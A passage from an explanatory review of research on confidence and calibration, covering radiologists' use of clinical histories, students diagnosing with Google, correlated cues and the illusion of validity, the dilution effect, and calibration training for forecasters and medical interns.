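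Two radiologists in another study read 100 abdominal scans, first with the original request and then with a questionnaire filled in by the patient. The questionnaire helped the first radiologist find the cause of pain in seven more cases and the second in four. The first radiologist's confidence also rose more, by 0.8 points compared with 0.2, but two readers are too few to establish a pattern.

The studies in the review were of only moderate quality, with a median score of 4 out of 9. In most of them, the same readers assessed the same images twice, often months apart, and only one study had a control group. Some of the improvement could therefore come from seeing an image again. Two studies found no improvement in accuracy, including one in which five readers assessed 247 chest X-rays with and without a general clinical history.

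### Medical students with a search engine

A radiologist receives information that a colleague has selected, whereas someone searching the web has to decide what to ask and which answer to accept. In *Relationship between diagnostic accuracy and self-confidence among medical students* (2025), Yanagita, Ishizuka and colleagues asked 48 Japanese students to diagnose ten vignettes, first unaided and then with Google. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 76.2%, and confidence from 4.9 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale.

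The average conceals a problem, which appears when the answers are grouped by whether they were right before and after the search:

| Before the search | After the search | Number of answers | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 286 | +0.87 |
| Wrong | Right | 72 | +2.00 |
| Right | Wrong | 13 | +0.46 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 99 | +1.20 |

Students who corrected a mistake became much more confident, as they should have. But confidence also rose by 1.2 points when students were wrong both times, more than when they were right both times. Confidence rose in 75 of the 99 cases with two wrong answers and fell in only 5. Across all cases, confidence rose by an average of about 1.1 points whether the final answer was right or wrong.

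Searching was still worthwhile, since it corrected 72 wrong answers and made only 13 correct ones wrong. But anyone relying on the diagnoses should not treat the extra confidence as a sign that a particular one is right.

In interviews, some students said they had looked for information about the first disease they thought of and felt reassured when it matched. Others found so many possible diseases that they became less sure. As in Oskamp's study, part of the rise in confidence may also have come from answering the same question again. The vignettes described typical cases of common diseases, and seven qualified physicians had diagnosed them all correctly. Google may help less with rare diseases, especially since common ones tend to appear first in the results, as one student noted.

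### When does clinical information justify more confidence?

New information justifies more confidence in a diagnosis when it is more likely to be true of patients with that disease than of patients with the alternatives. The exact site of a pain can justify more confidence that a patient has a fracture. A cough does little to distinguish influenza from a cold, so it should barely change confidence in either, however many other symptoms are already known.

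The information also has to be correct, and it has to inform the doctor's reading of the other evidence without replacing it. In a small chest X-ray study included in Castillo and colleagues' review, a history that hinted at the abnormality raised the share of abnormalities that readers found from 38% to 84%. But all nine false alarms were also findings that the history had suggested. In another study, radiologists read children's chest X-rays that were hard to interpret. When the history suggested bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways, they reported more signs of disease on normal X-rays but not on those of children who had bronchiolitis, so the history made them slightly worse overall.

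A third study compared CT reports written with and without the referring doctor's request. In five cases the request contained incorrect information, and in three of these it made the report less accurate. A radiologist usually can't tell which requests are wrong. If most are right, she can reasonably become more confident when a request supports what she sees, even though this will sometimes mislead her. She becomes overconfident if she treats a request as more reliable than requests generally are, or if she notices a shadow only because of the request and then counts it as independent support for the information in the request.

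The timing of the history also matters. In one of the studies, nine readers assessed X-rays of children's chests and abdomens. Their AUROC for detecting abnormalities was 0.675 without a history, 0.745 when they read the history first and 0.693 when they read it after looking at the image, which was not significantly better than having no history. A history seems to help mainly by guiding the search, so a radiologist who reads it afterwards and finds that it fits their interpretation has less reason to feel reassured than one who used it to look more carefully.

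Confidence should also be able to fall. Hausmann, Kiesel and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity for multimorbidity*, showed physicians patient videos in three parts and asked how confident they were in each disease they suspected. As the physicians saw more, their confidence generally rose for correct diagnoses and fell for incorrect ones. In contrast, confidence rose for most of the students who were wrong both before and after searching the web. One reason may be that the physicians rated several suspected diseases, including some they later ruled out, while the students rated only the diagnosis they had chosen.

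## Why can confidence keep rising when accuracy does not?

New information can fail to improve accuracy because it overlaps with earlier information. If three newspapers reprint the same news agency report, someone who reads all three learns no more than someone who reads one. But a reader who treats them as three independent confirmations will become more confident.

### How many independent cues are forty cues worth?

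Most overlap is only partial. Two cues are correlated when their errors tend to go in the same direction, so the second cue corrects some of the first one's mistakes but repeats others. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of correlated sources is worth some smaller number of independent ones, and that this number often has a very low ceiling. In the simplest case, the errors follow a normal distribution, are equally large on average and all have the same correlation, ρ, with each other. For that case, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give this formula for k sources:

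effective number of sources = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The k sources provide as much information as k independent sources when ρ is 0, but only as much as one source when ρ is 1, because they then all make the same errors.

Suppose each cue's error has a variance of 1, with ρ of it coming from an error common to all the cues and 1 − ρ from an error specific to each one. The correlation between any two cues' errors is then ρ. When a judge averages k cues, the specific errors tend to cancel out and their variance shrinks to (1 − ρ)/k, but the common error stays the same size. The average therefore has an error variance of ρ + (1 − ρ)/k. Averaging n independent cues would give a variance of 1/n, so the effective number of independent cues is 1 divided by the variance. As k grows, this number levels off at 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.5, even a thousand cues reduce error less than two independent ones would.

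Suppose a judge has to predict whether a company's profits will rise or fall, and both are equally likely. Each cue is a number that averages +0.4 if profits will rise and −0.4 if they will fall, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. If she goes by the sign of a single cue, she will be right 65.5% of the time. If she has several cues, she does best to go by the sign of their average, and her accuracy is Φ(0.4 × √n), where n is the effective number of cues and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If she wrongly assumes that the cues are independent, she will use the actual number of cues for n when she calculates her expected accuracy.

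| Cues | Effective number | Best achievable accuracy | Accuracy she expects if she assumes independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 69.7% | 81.4% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 70.5% | 89.7% |
| 20 | 1.90 | 71.0% | 96.3% |
| 40 | 1.95 | 71.2% | 99.4% |

When she goes from 5 cues to 40, her accuracy rises by 1.5 points and the accuracy she expects rises by 18. Mistakenly treating the cues as independent makes her overconfident but doesn't make her predictions worse, because she goes by the same average either way.

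Real cues don't all have the same correlation with each other, but the returns diminish in other cases too. Shao and colleagues studied yes-or-no reports that were each right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth three independent reports if their errors were uncorrelated, 1.7 if the correlation was 0.3, 1.3 if it was 0.6, and one if the reports were copies. (They were studying language models, which can double-count reports as people do.)

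Slovic's handicappers were much less extreme than the judge in the table. Their confidence rose by about 11 points between 5 and 40 variables, so they probably didn't treat every variable as independent. But a judge who fully recognised the overlap would hardly have become more confident. Psychologists have proposed several reasons why people's confidence rises anyway, and Harvey (1997) concluded in a review that no single theory could explain everything that affects confidence.

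### Evidence that fits together

In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Kahneman and Tversky argue that people are confident in a prediction when it fits the evidence better than the alternatives do. Consistent evidence improves the fit, so people are more confident that a student will get a B average if she has two Bs than if she has an A and a C. But cues often agree because they are correlated, and correlated cues contain less information, so this overlap can raise people's confidence when it should limit it.

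Kahneman and Tversky tested this by asking people to predict students' grades from pairs of aptitude tests. They told participants that all the tests predicted grades equally well, but that the two tests in one pair were highly correlated and the two in the other pair were not. The scores participants saw matched this description. To control for the tests' names, they swapped the names between the pairs for half the participants.

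Two uncorrelated tests predict grades better than two correlated ones. For instance, if each test alone has a correlation of 0.4 with grades, two uncorrelated tests together have a correlation of 0.57 with grades. If the tests have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, their combined correlation with grades is only 0.42. Yet participants were more confident when they used the correlated pair, whether the grades they predicted were high or low. Kahneman and Tversky called this kind of unjustified confidence the illusion of validity.

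On this view, confidence depends on how well the evidence agrees rather than how much there is. A new cue that clashes with the others should make people less confident, even if it is independent and improves their predictions. The experiment supports the claim about agreement, but it doesn't show that people become more confident as the number of cues grows, because participants always had two tests.

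Telling people that their evidence is poor reduces their overconfidence but does not eliminate it. In another of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, participants read short descriptions of five ninth-grade boys and guessed which of nine subjects each was now studying in graduate school. The researchers told one group that students like them were right about 55% of the time, and told another group that the figure was about 27%. Average confidence was 70% in the first group and 56% in the second, which was about twice the accuracy the second group had been told to expect.

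### Extreme evidence and reliable evidence

Tversky's research report *Decision Under Conflict* (1990) presents a different explanation, which he developed with Dale Griffin. They distinguish the strength of evidence, or how extreme it is, from its weight, or how reliable it is. A glowing letter of recommendation from someone who barely knows the candidate has high strength and low weight. Tversky and Griffin argue that people focus too much on strength and too little on weight.

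In one experiment, they asked 16 Stanford students to imagine a coin that lands on one side three times out of five when somebody spins it. The students didn't know which side. They saw the results of 12 sets of spins and estimated, for each set, the probability that the coin favoured heads. Each head multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the number of heads and tails matters. In four of the sets there were five more heads than tails, which makes the right answer 88% every time:

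| Heads | Tails | Share of heads | Right answer | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 88% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 2 | 78% | 88% | 77% |
| 11 | 6 | 65% | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19 | 14 | 58% | 88% | 60% |

The students' confidence roughly followed the share of heads. Across all 12 sets, that share affected their confidence almost six times as much as the number of spins did, although the two should have counted equally. The students were slightly overconfident after five heads in a row and very underconfident after 33 spins.

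This theory's most distinctive prediction is that people will be underconfident when they have plenty of evidence, and there is some support for it outside games of chance. Tversky and Griffin asked 60 students to predict how they would answer a poll of social and political attitudes, then gave them the poll a couple of months later. The students' average confidence was 81%, but they were right 87% of the time. Another 111 students, who predicted public events such as football results and television ratings, were 77% confident and 62% accurate. This fits the theory, because people know far more about their own opinions than about next week's football. However, the two sets of questions also differed in many other ways.

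The theory is less helpful for explaining why confidence rises with more information. If people neglect the amount of evidence, thirty-five extra variables shouldn't make a handicapper much more confident unless they also make the favourite look better. Something similar may have happened in Oskamp's experiment, since a long life story can leave a vivid impression of somebody while containing little that helps with the questions, but nobody measured how strong the judges' impressions were. The coin experiment also counts against a simple double-counting explanation, because spins are independent and the students gave them too little weight rather than too much.

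Tversky and Griffin found another error that does make it easier for confidence to rise. In a further experiment, 50 students saw nine heads in 12 spins and had to judge whether the coin was a type that landed heads 60% of the time or another type. When the other type landed heads 50% of the time, the students were 75% confident that the coin was the first type, and the correct figure was 72%. When the other type landed heads 25% of the time, their confidence rose only to 80%, though the correct figure was 99.8%. They mostly considered how well the evidence fitted one possibility and largely ignored how well it fitted the other. This made them underconfident in the second case. But a fact that fits both possibilities equally well would make people with this habit more confident, when it should not change their confidence.

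### Reasons for the chosen answer

People may also become overconfident because they mainly think of reasons why they are right. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, tested this with general-knowledge questions that had two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. In the first experiment, volunteers answered ten questions in the normal way. For another ten, they first had to list every reason they could think of for and against each answer, and rate how strong each reason was.

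In the normal condition, the 68 people with usable results were 72.0% confident and 62.9% accurate. When they listed reasons, they were 69.7% confident and 66.9% accurate, so their overconfidence fell from about 9 percentage points to about 3. The rise in accuracy may have been due to chance, but the fall in confidence was statistically significant.

The second experiment tested whether writing reasons simply made people think harder. People chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Each group had first answered other questions without giving reasons.

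| Reasons requested | Overconfidence without reasons | Overconfidence with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One for the chosen answer | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
| One against it | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| One of each | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |

Asking people for a reason against their chosen answer significantly improved calibration, but the improvement was small, and the fall in average overconfidence could have been chance. Asking for a reason for the answer made almost no difference. This suggests that people already think of such reasons without prompting, and that effort alone does not explain the improvement. Many people also found it difficult to argue against their own answers. The researchers had to exclude 11 of the 66 people asked to do so because they wrote only or mostly reasons for their answers.

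The reasons from the first experiment show the imbalance more clearly. The stronger people rated their first reason for the chosen answer, the more confident they were, with a correlation of 0.66. Their confidence had practically no correlation with the strength of their first reason against that answer or for the other one.

All of these people were searching their memories, so Koriat and colleagues didn't test what happens when somebody receives new material. But their explanation would easily extend to a case file. Each new section supplies new facts, and a reader who looks for support will usually find some. The explanation also shows why asking for one supporting reason had no effect: people had already counted the reason they wrote down. A new supporting fact might have a large effect because they haven't counted it yet.

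If this explanation is right, the same file will affect people differently depending on which answer they already favour. Some of the medical students did something similar when they searched Google for their first guess. But people do not ignore all contrary evidence. The Turkish students in the football experiment became less confident when the team they had picked was losing at half-time. A losing score is hard to overlook, but people may never think of a reason against their own answer unless somebody asks for one.

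### More cues than a person can combine

Tsai and colleagues attribute the gap between confidence and accuracy to a limit on how much evidence people can use, whereas the explanations so far concern how people interpret it. In their account, extra cues may contain useful information, but people can't combine so many effectively and don't allow for this when judging how confident to be.

In the example of company profits, even small mistakes in averaging can cancel out the benefit of more cues. Going from 5 to 40 cues reduces the error variance of their average from 0.60 to 0.51. Suppose the judge averages 5 cues perfectly but makes random mistakes when averaging 40. If those mistakes have a standard deviation of 0.3, less than a third of the error in a single cue, they add 0.09 to the variance and her accuracy falls back to 69.7%. The handicappers' growing inconsistency suggests that they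 made such mistakes.

Accuracy can stay flat because the cues overlap or because the judge is limited in how well she can use them. If the cues overlap, nobody could do much better with 40 than with 5, and the only remedy is to find different information. If the judge is the problem, a simple statistical formula using the same 40 cues should outperform her, and its lead should grow with more cues. Researchers could test this by fitting a formula to one set of past races or football games and comparing its accuracy with the experts' on another set. They would need many cases to detect the difference, because in the worked example even a perfect formula would gain only 1.5 points from the extra 35 cues.

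Under this explanation, people should become more confident as they get more cues, even if the cues conflict, provided they think the cues are relevant. The illusion of validity, by contrast, requires the extra cues to agree with each other.

### When irrelevant facts make people less sure

Extra information does not always raise confidence. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) describes experiments by Richard Nisbett and two colleagues in which people predicted a student's grades from the number of hours he studied each week. When they also learned irrelevant facts, such as how many plants he kept, their predictions moved closer to the average. Psychologists call this the dilution effect.

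Tetlock and Boettger repeated the experiment with a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. They told participants to predict the average grade, 3.0, if they felt they had no useful information. People who knew only Robert's study hours predicted a grade about 0.58 away from the average. People who also learned facts such as how often he played tennis predicted a grade only 0.32 away.

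A prediction closer to the average isn't necessarily less confident, but participants also rated their confidence directly. Adding irrelevant or contradictory facts to the study hours made people less sure. They averaged 3.99, compared with 5.13 for those who read the study hours alone or with facts that pointed the same way.

Some participants expected to explain their impressions in a recorded interview. This made the dilution effect worse: the distance of their predictions from the average fell from 0.62 to 0.11. They appear to have worked harder to find meaning in facts that had none. One decided that Robert was emotionally unstable because he had never dated anyone for more than two months, and another decided that his cheerfulness meant he was superficial.

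Useless facts can also make people ignore useful ones. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, participants knew that a group consisted of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. When they knew nothing else about a person in the group, they said there was a 70% chance that he was an engineer. When they read a description that fitted both professions equally well, they said 50%.

The theory about strength and weight explains one version of dilution especially well. *Dilution Effects in Perceptual Information Integration* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment by James Shanteau in which people judged which of two boxes a series of beads came from. One box was 70% white and 30% red, and the other had the opposite mix. After two white beads, people were 69.3% sure that the beads came from the mostly white box. After another white and a red, they were 64.0% sure, and after one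 more of each, 60.6%. A white bead and a red bead cancel out, so the right answer was 84% throughout. As with the coins, people seem to have responded to the share of white beads, which fell from 100% to 75% and then 67%.

Dilution is harder to reconcile with the idea that people become more confident whenever they have more facts. The illusion of validity can account for it, because a tennis racket and a few pot plants make Robert look less like a typical failing student. Peters and Rothbart found support for this explanation in two experiments, reported in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*. Irrelevant facts that are typical of the group can eliminate or even reverse the effect. So a useless fact can raise or lower confidence, depending on whether it seems to fit. This may be why useless patient details made participants more confident in one of the medical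 studies.

*The conversational basis for the dilution effect* adds that people usually expect what others tell them to be relevant. If an experimenter mentions Robert's plants, they presumably matter. A participant who reasons this way is misjudging the experimenter's intentions rather than the evidence, and might make better use of facts she came across herself.

It is also unclear whether dilution makes judgments worse. In *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues asked people to judge the exact strength of simple visual evidence. People judged it accurately when they saw useful and useless evidence together, but overestimated the useful evidence when they saw it alone. Sanborn and colleagues think people who saw only the useful evidence guessed the missing features. If so, the useless evidence corrected their overestimate.

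But Hotaling and colleagues found that additional evidence could cause errors. They asked 19 students to assign blended faces to one of two families. When one half of a face was strong evidence for a family and the other half was weak evidence for the same family, the students were less accurate than when they saw only the strong half. Their confidence followed a similar pattern. This would happen if people averaged the strength of the two halves instead of adding them. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, though, because students were more accurate with two weak halves than with one.

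### More confident in a prediction, but less certain about the quantity

Most participants in the studies described so far chose an answer and said how likely it was to be right. In *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities*, Peterson and Pitz (1986) asked some participants for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the true quantity. As usual, these ranges were too narrow. But with more information, the ranges became wider and the predictions more accurate, so overconfidence fell, whereas in Oskamp's and Slovic's studies it rose.

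Peterson and Pitz (1988), in *Confidence, Uncertainty, and the Use of Information*, showed that both results can be correct. Across four experiments, more information made people more confident that their predictions were right but less certain about the value they were predicting. This looks contradictory, because someone who is surer that her prediction is right should consider fewer other values plausible.

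Peterson and Pitz suggest that when people judge a prediction, they look for reasons it should be accurate, such as having plenty of information. When they give a range, they use the same information to imagine different outcomes. For example, a teacher who knows only that a pupil got 80% on her last test might expect her to get 75–85% on the next. If he then learns that she has a new tutor but has recently been ill, he can imagine both a much better result and a much worse one. He may widen his range to 65–90%, yet feel better qualified to make a prediction.

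More information should reduce uncertainty on average, so people who widen their ranges are departing from statistical theory. Widening helped in the 1986 experiment because the original ranges were too narrow. If those ranges had been wide enough to begin with, widening them would have made people underconfident.

Some explanations for rising confidence therefore don't apply when people give a range. Thinking mainly of reasons for a chosen answer can make someone too sure of it, but a person who gives a range doesn't have to defend a single value. Evidence that fits together should narrow a range, while varied facts should widen it. Peterson and Pitz's results are easiest to explain if people treat the amount of information as a sign that their predictions are good, and use its content to think of possible outcomes.

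Tversky and Griffin note that overconfidence also shrinks greatly or disappears when studies ask people how many of their answers are right overall, instead of how sure they are of each one. People can believe each of their answers while knowing that some must be wrong.

The rise in confidence also depends on whether people can compare different amounts of information. In Peterson and Pitz's 1988 experiments, confidence rose more clearly with the amount of information when the same people made predictions with different amounts than when each person had only one amount. This suggests that Oskamp and Slovic used the design most likely to make confidence rise, because each of their judges saw the amount of information increase.

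## Can people be trained to state accurate confidence?

Most people rarely write down how sure they are of a judgment, so they have no record that could reveal overconfidence. Calibration training creates one. Trainees answer a long series of questions, give a probability for each answer, and then see how often they were right at each level of confidence. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* gives the example of someone who is right only 65% of the time when she says "80%". She can then say "65%" whenever she has the feeling she used to call 80%. A trainee can practise on hundreds of questions in a few hours.

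*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports an experiment in which people completed 11 sessions of 200 questions each, with detailed feedback after every session. The trainees improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions produced similar results. According to Koriat and colleagues, overconfidence among 12 trainees fell from 6.3 to 2.0 percentage points. The average squared gap between their confidence and accuracy fell from 0.015 to 0.005, so a typical gap shrank from about 12 points to 7. People who listed reasons for and against each answer improved about as much without any feedback.

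The trainees' improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Koriat and colleagues point out that it failed to carry over even when the probability scale was the same and only the subject matter differed. The trainees may have improved so quickly because they only had to learn a simple adjustment to the numbers they reported, such as saying "65%" instead of "80%". But if overconfidence came only from how people use the numbers, the same adjustment should have worked on any set of questions. Overconfidence must therefore come partly from how people weigh the evidence on a particular subject, and an adjustment that suits one subject may be too large or too small for another.

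### Three months to a year later

Some of the trainees took another test between three months and a year after their training. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How well do probability experts assess probabilities?*, compared 15 of them with 12 untrained people and 8 experts who had read the research on overconfidence. The experts included Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. Everyone answered 500 questions with two options, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami had more people.

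| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.4% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Overconfidence | 5.7 points | −2.9 points | −6.8 points |
| Average squared gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Change in confidence when accuracy changes by 10 points | 3.7 points | 3.0 points | 6.0 points |

The trained group was the best calibrated. Its members said they were 100% confident in about 10% of their answers and got 96% of those right, while untrained people said so for 22% of theirs and got 85% of those right. All eight experts were underconfident. They knew that people tend to be overconfident and seem to have overcorrected.

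The last row of the table is less encouraging. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff divided the questions into an easy half and a hard half by the ratio between the two numbers in each question, so two cities of similar size made a hard question. Accuracy was 81% on the easy half and 58% on the hard half, but confidence changed much less. The trained group was no better than the untrained group at adjusting confidence to difficulty. The experts were better at it, though Lichtenstein and Fischhoff could not explain how they did it.

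Suppose a trained person is perfectly calibrated on questions where she gets 67% right. If she gets only 55% right on harder questions, her confidence will fall by less than 4 points, and she will be overconfident by about 8. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warn that the trained group may have been lucky, because the new test was about as difficult as their training. Six people in that group had also seen the same 500 questions before, though never the answers.

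A fixed adjustment would also have done little for Oskamp's judges, whose overconfidence grew from 7 points to 25 as they read the file. If they had learned to subtract 7 points from their confidence, they would have been almost perfectly calibrated at the start but still 18 points too confident at the end. To do better, they would have had to notice that the later sections weren't helping.

### Why are weather forecasters well calibrated?

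Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips found in *Calibration of Probabilities* that most groups were poorly calibrated, except for weather forecasters, who had years of practice at giving probabilities. According to *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, the US National Weather Service has issued probabilities of rain nationwide since 1965, so researchers have very large sets of forecasts to check.

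Weather forecasting resembles continuous calibration training. Forecasters answer nearly the same question every day and soon find out whether it rained, with little room to argue about the outcome. The Weather Service also produces statistical forecasts for many variables, which can give forecasters a sensible starting point.

Staal and colleagues note that doctors rarely get feedback on their diagnoses, especially the wrong ones. A doctor who hears nothing more about a patient tends to assume the diagnosis was right.

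Feedback also matters for a mathematical reason. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that people should always expect to be calibrated if they know the outcomes of all previous events, but otherwise only if they think the events are independent. Imagine a forecaster who moves to a town where it rains on either 50% or 90% of days, and who thinks both rates equally likely. If she never learns whether it rained, her best forecast is 70% every day. She will be wrong by 20 points whichever rate is correct, though her reasoning was sound. If she can see whether it rained each day, she will soon know which rate is right.

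Kadane and Lichtenstein doubted that training people to be calibrated was worthwhile. Their result suggests that a training course is a poor substitute for regular feedback, since the feedback stops when the course ends. But many important judgments are about events that happen only once or whose outcomes aren't known for months.

### An hour of training before a year of forecasting

The US intelligence community sponsored a series of tournaments that tested the effect of training on forecasts of political and economic events. Volunteers estimated probabilities, such as the chance that Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date, and could update them as often as they liked until the question closed. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average in the first two years.

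In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not. The training took about 45 minutes at the start of the forecasting year. It covered overconfidence and other common errors, but it mostly taught reasoning rather than giving people practice with feedback. For example, people learned to average several estimates and to ask how often similar events had happened.

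The trained forecasters did better in all four years of the tournament, as Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, report. The table gives average scores on Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2:

| Year | Brier score without training | Brier score with training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
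| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

In the first year, a second course, on imagining different scenarios, improved scores by 11%. The gains from training are roughly 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations after adjusting for question difficulty. That is a good result for less than an hour of training, and the trained forecasters were still ahead at the end of each year. But the figures cover only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year, and most of the volunteers were highly educated. Less motivated people might gain less.

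Practice alone did not have the same effect. In the second year, untrained forecasters who had taken part before scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. In the third year, they scored slightly worse than newcomers. Unlike weather forecasters, they waited months for most results, and each question was different. Learning whether Silvio Berlusconi had resigned as Italy's prime minister wouldn't have helped them much with a question about Russian missiles. People who updated their forecasts more often tended to be more accurate, but they may also have been keener or better informed.

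A very short course can also help with unfamiliar questions. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of the harder version of their training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved accuracy. This evidence is weaker than the tournament's because the researchers relied on statistical matching to make the groups comparable.

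Forecasters in the tournament became more accurate as they received more information. In the first year, the average score of untrained people who worked alone improved from 0.44 in the first week of a question to 0.31 in the last. Don Moore and several members of the tournament team studied three years of forecasts and found that confidence rose at about the same rate as accuracy. Forecasters were overconfident by only about 3 points on average.

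This is very different from what Oskamp found, probably because the new information was much more useful. If two governments have not signed a treaty three days before the deadline, they probably won't sign it in time, so a forecaster is usually right to become more confident at that point.

### Did training improve knowledge, calibration or consistency?

Trained forecasters may have improved their Brier scores by using evidence better, correcting a systematic error such as overconfidence, or becoming more consistent. The score alone can't distinguish these explanations. In 2021, Ville Satopää and colleagues analysed the tournament with a model that separates them, using the terms information, bias and noise.

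A simplified version shows how each affects the score. Suppose a forecaster's information supports a probability of t. She reports t plus a constant error, b (bias), plus a random error with a standard deviation of s (noise). Using the scale on which 1 is the worst possible score,

expected Brier score = average of t(1 − t) + b² + s²

Better information moves t closer to 0 or 1, which shrinks the first term. A constant error of 5 points adds only 0.0025 to the score, while random errors of 15 points add 0.0225.

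The first year's improvement of 0.04 equals 0.02 on this scale. To gain that much by reducing bias alone, forecasters would have had to remove a constant error of about 14 points. An average overconfidence of 3 points worsens the score by less than 0.001, so correcting it could explain only a small part of the improvement. Satopää and colleagues found that lower noise contributed to the gains from training, working in teams and grouping the best forecasters together.

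Noise can also make people poorly calibrated when they are not overconfident on average. Suppose a forecaster answers many questions that all deserve a forecast of 70%, but depending on her mood, she says 90% for half of them and 50% for the rest. Her average forecast is right, but only about 70% of the events she calls 90% likely will happen. Training that makes her more consistent will improve her calibration without making her more cautious. Mellers and colleagues found that training improved both calibration and discrimination, as less noise would.

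The handicappers' growing inconsistency may also have contributed to their overconfidence, because anyone who picks the horse they rate highest tends to pick one whose chances they have overrated.

Extra research probably doesn't explain why the trained forecasters did better, because they spent no more time on the tournament than the others. In the fourth year, they could tick boxes to show which principles they had used in each forecast. Forecasts that used comparison classes (groups of similar past events) scored better than the rest. Those that used the principles about political institutions and leaders had no such advantage. The forecasters chose which principles to use and reported their own choices, so this doesn't prove that comparison classes caused the improvement. But starting from the same past frequency each time is an obvious way to become more consistent.

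Chang and colleagues use the Iraq war to illustrate the value of a comparison class. Before the 2003 invasion, US intelligence considered it highly probable that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but an inquiry later found that it had none. At the time, about 13% of the world's countries had such weapons, as did about 17% of those in the Middle East. An analyst who started from 17% would have needed very strong evidence to become almost certain that Iraq had them, though these figures alone could not show whether it did.

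Different kinds of training can also improve different skills. Stone and Opel (2000) used slides of artworks to compare feedback on people's own judgments with teaching about the art. The feedback improved calibration, while the teaching improved discrimination. A course that teaches a subject without giving trainees feedback on their judgments may therefore leave them better informed but still poorly calibrated.

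### Medical interns and chest X-rays

Staal and colleagues gave 125 Dutch medical interns 20 chest X-rays to diagnose. After each one, some interns learned only whether they were right. Others saw the correct diagnosis and an explanation, and the rest received no feedback. The interns then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback, choosing from five options each time. The 116 who finished had these results, with confidence converted from a ten-point scale to percentages:

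| Feedback | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 57.4% | 8 points |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 63.8% | −1 point |
| Correct diagnosis with explanation | 68% | 63.9% | −4 points |

Feedback eliminated the interns' overconfidence because their accuracy rose by 16 to 19 points while their confidence rose by only about 6. This resembles Fischhoff and Slovic's handwriting experiment, where labelled examples taught people the task. As Staal and colleagues acknowledge, the interns may have learned a lot about X-rays without learning anything about judging their own confidence.

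Their main measure of calibration was how closely confidence followed accuracy from one intern to the next (R²), so a group could score well on it and still be overconfident. The relationship was weak in every group, with an R² of 0.05 without feedback, 0.12 for interns who learned only whether they were right, and 0.19 for those who also saw explanations.

The interns also adjusted their confidence too little for difficulty. On the difficult X-rays their accuracy was 25 points lower than on the easy ones, but their confidence was only 9 points lower. That is 3.7 points of confidence for every 10 points of accuracy, the same as for the untrained people who answered questions about cities and dates. The exact match is a coincidence. Only two of the ten test X-rays were difficult, so the comparison is weak evidence, as is the finding that feedback didn't improve calibration on difficult cases.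 The interns took the test immediately after the feedback, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasted.

### When does it pay to keep looking?

Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013), in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, found that more evidence often makes people better forecasters, which matters if training can teach people to look for more evidence. In their first study, 183 people saw a screen of mixed objects, such as balls in four colours, for four seconds and had to say which type was the most common. They could look again as many times as they wanted. People who looked more often were more accurate, more confident and better calibrated.

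Careful people may look more often and also be better at the task for other reasons. In the second study, Haran and colleagues therefore decided at random whether each of 220 people would have two, five or eight looks:

| Looks | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.0% | 55.7% | −5.3 points |
| 5 | 71.7% | 63.7% | −8.0 points |
| 8 | 71.0% | 70.1% | −0.9 points |

Going from two looks to five improved accuracy by almost 11 points. Going from five to eight raised confidence by 6 points but left accuracy flat. So the study doesn't contradict Slovic's. His handicappers chose their five most valuable variables before getting any others, so they may have been past the point where more information helped.

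The extra confidence also made the participants better calibrated here because, unlike the handicappers, they were underconfident after five looks.

Oskamp's and Slovic's designs left open whether confidence rose because people answered the same question repeatedly or because they saw the amount of information increase between answers. In this experiment, each person's number of looks stayed the same across tasks, and they answered only after the last look. Confidence still rose with the number of looks, so neither explanation can account for the rise in this task.

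The third study shows that information can improve accuracy on some questions and reduce it on others. Two hundred people predicted ten American football games from a past season, and could ask for up to ten facts about the teams in each game. In the six games won by the team with the better record, people who asked for more facts were more accurate (correlation 0.31). In the other four, they were less accurate (correlation −0.50). The facts usually favoured the stronger team, so they tended to mislead people when that team lost.

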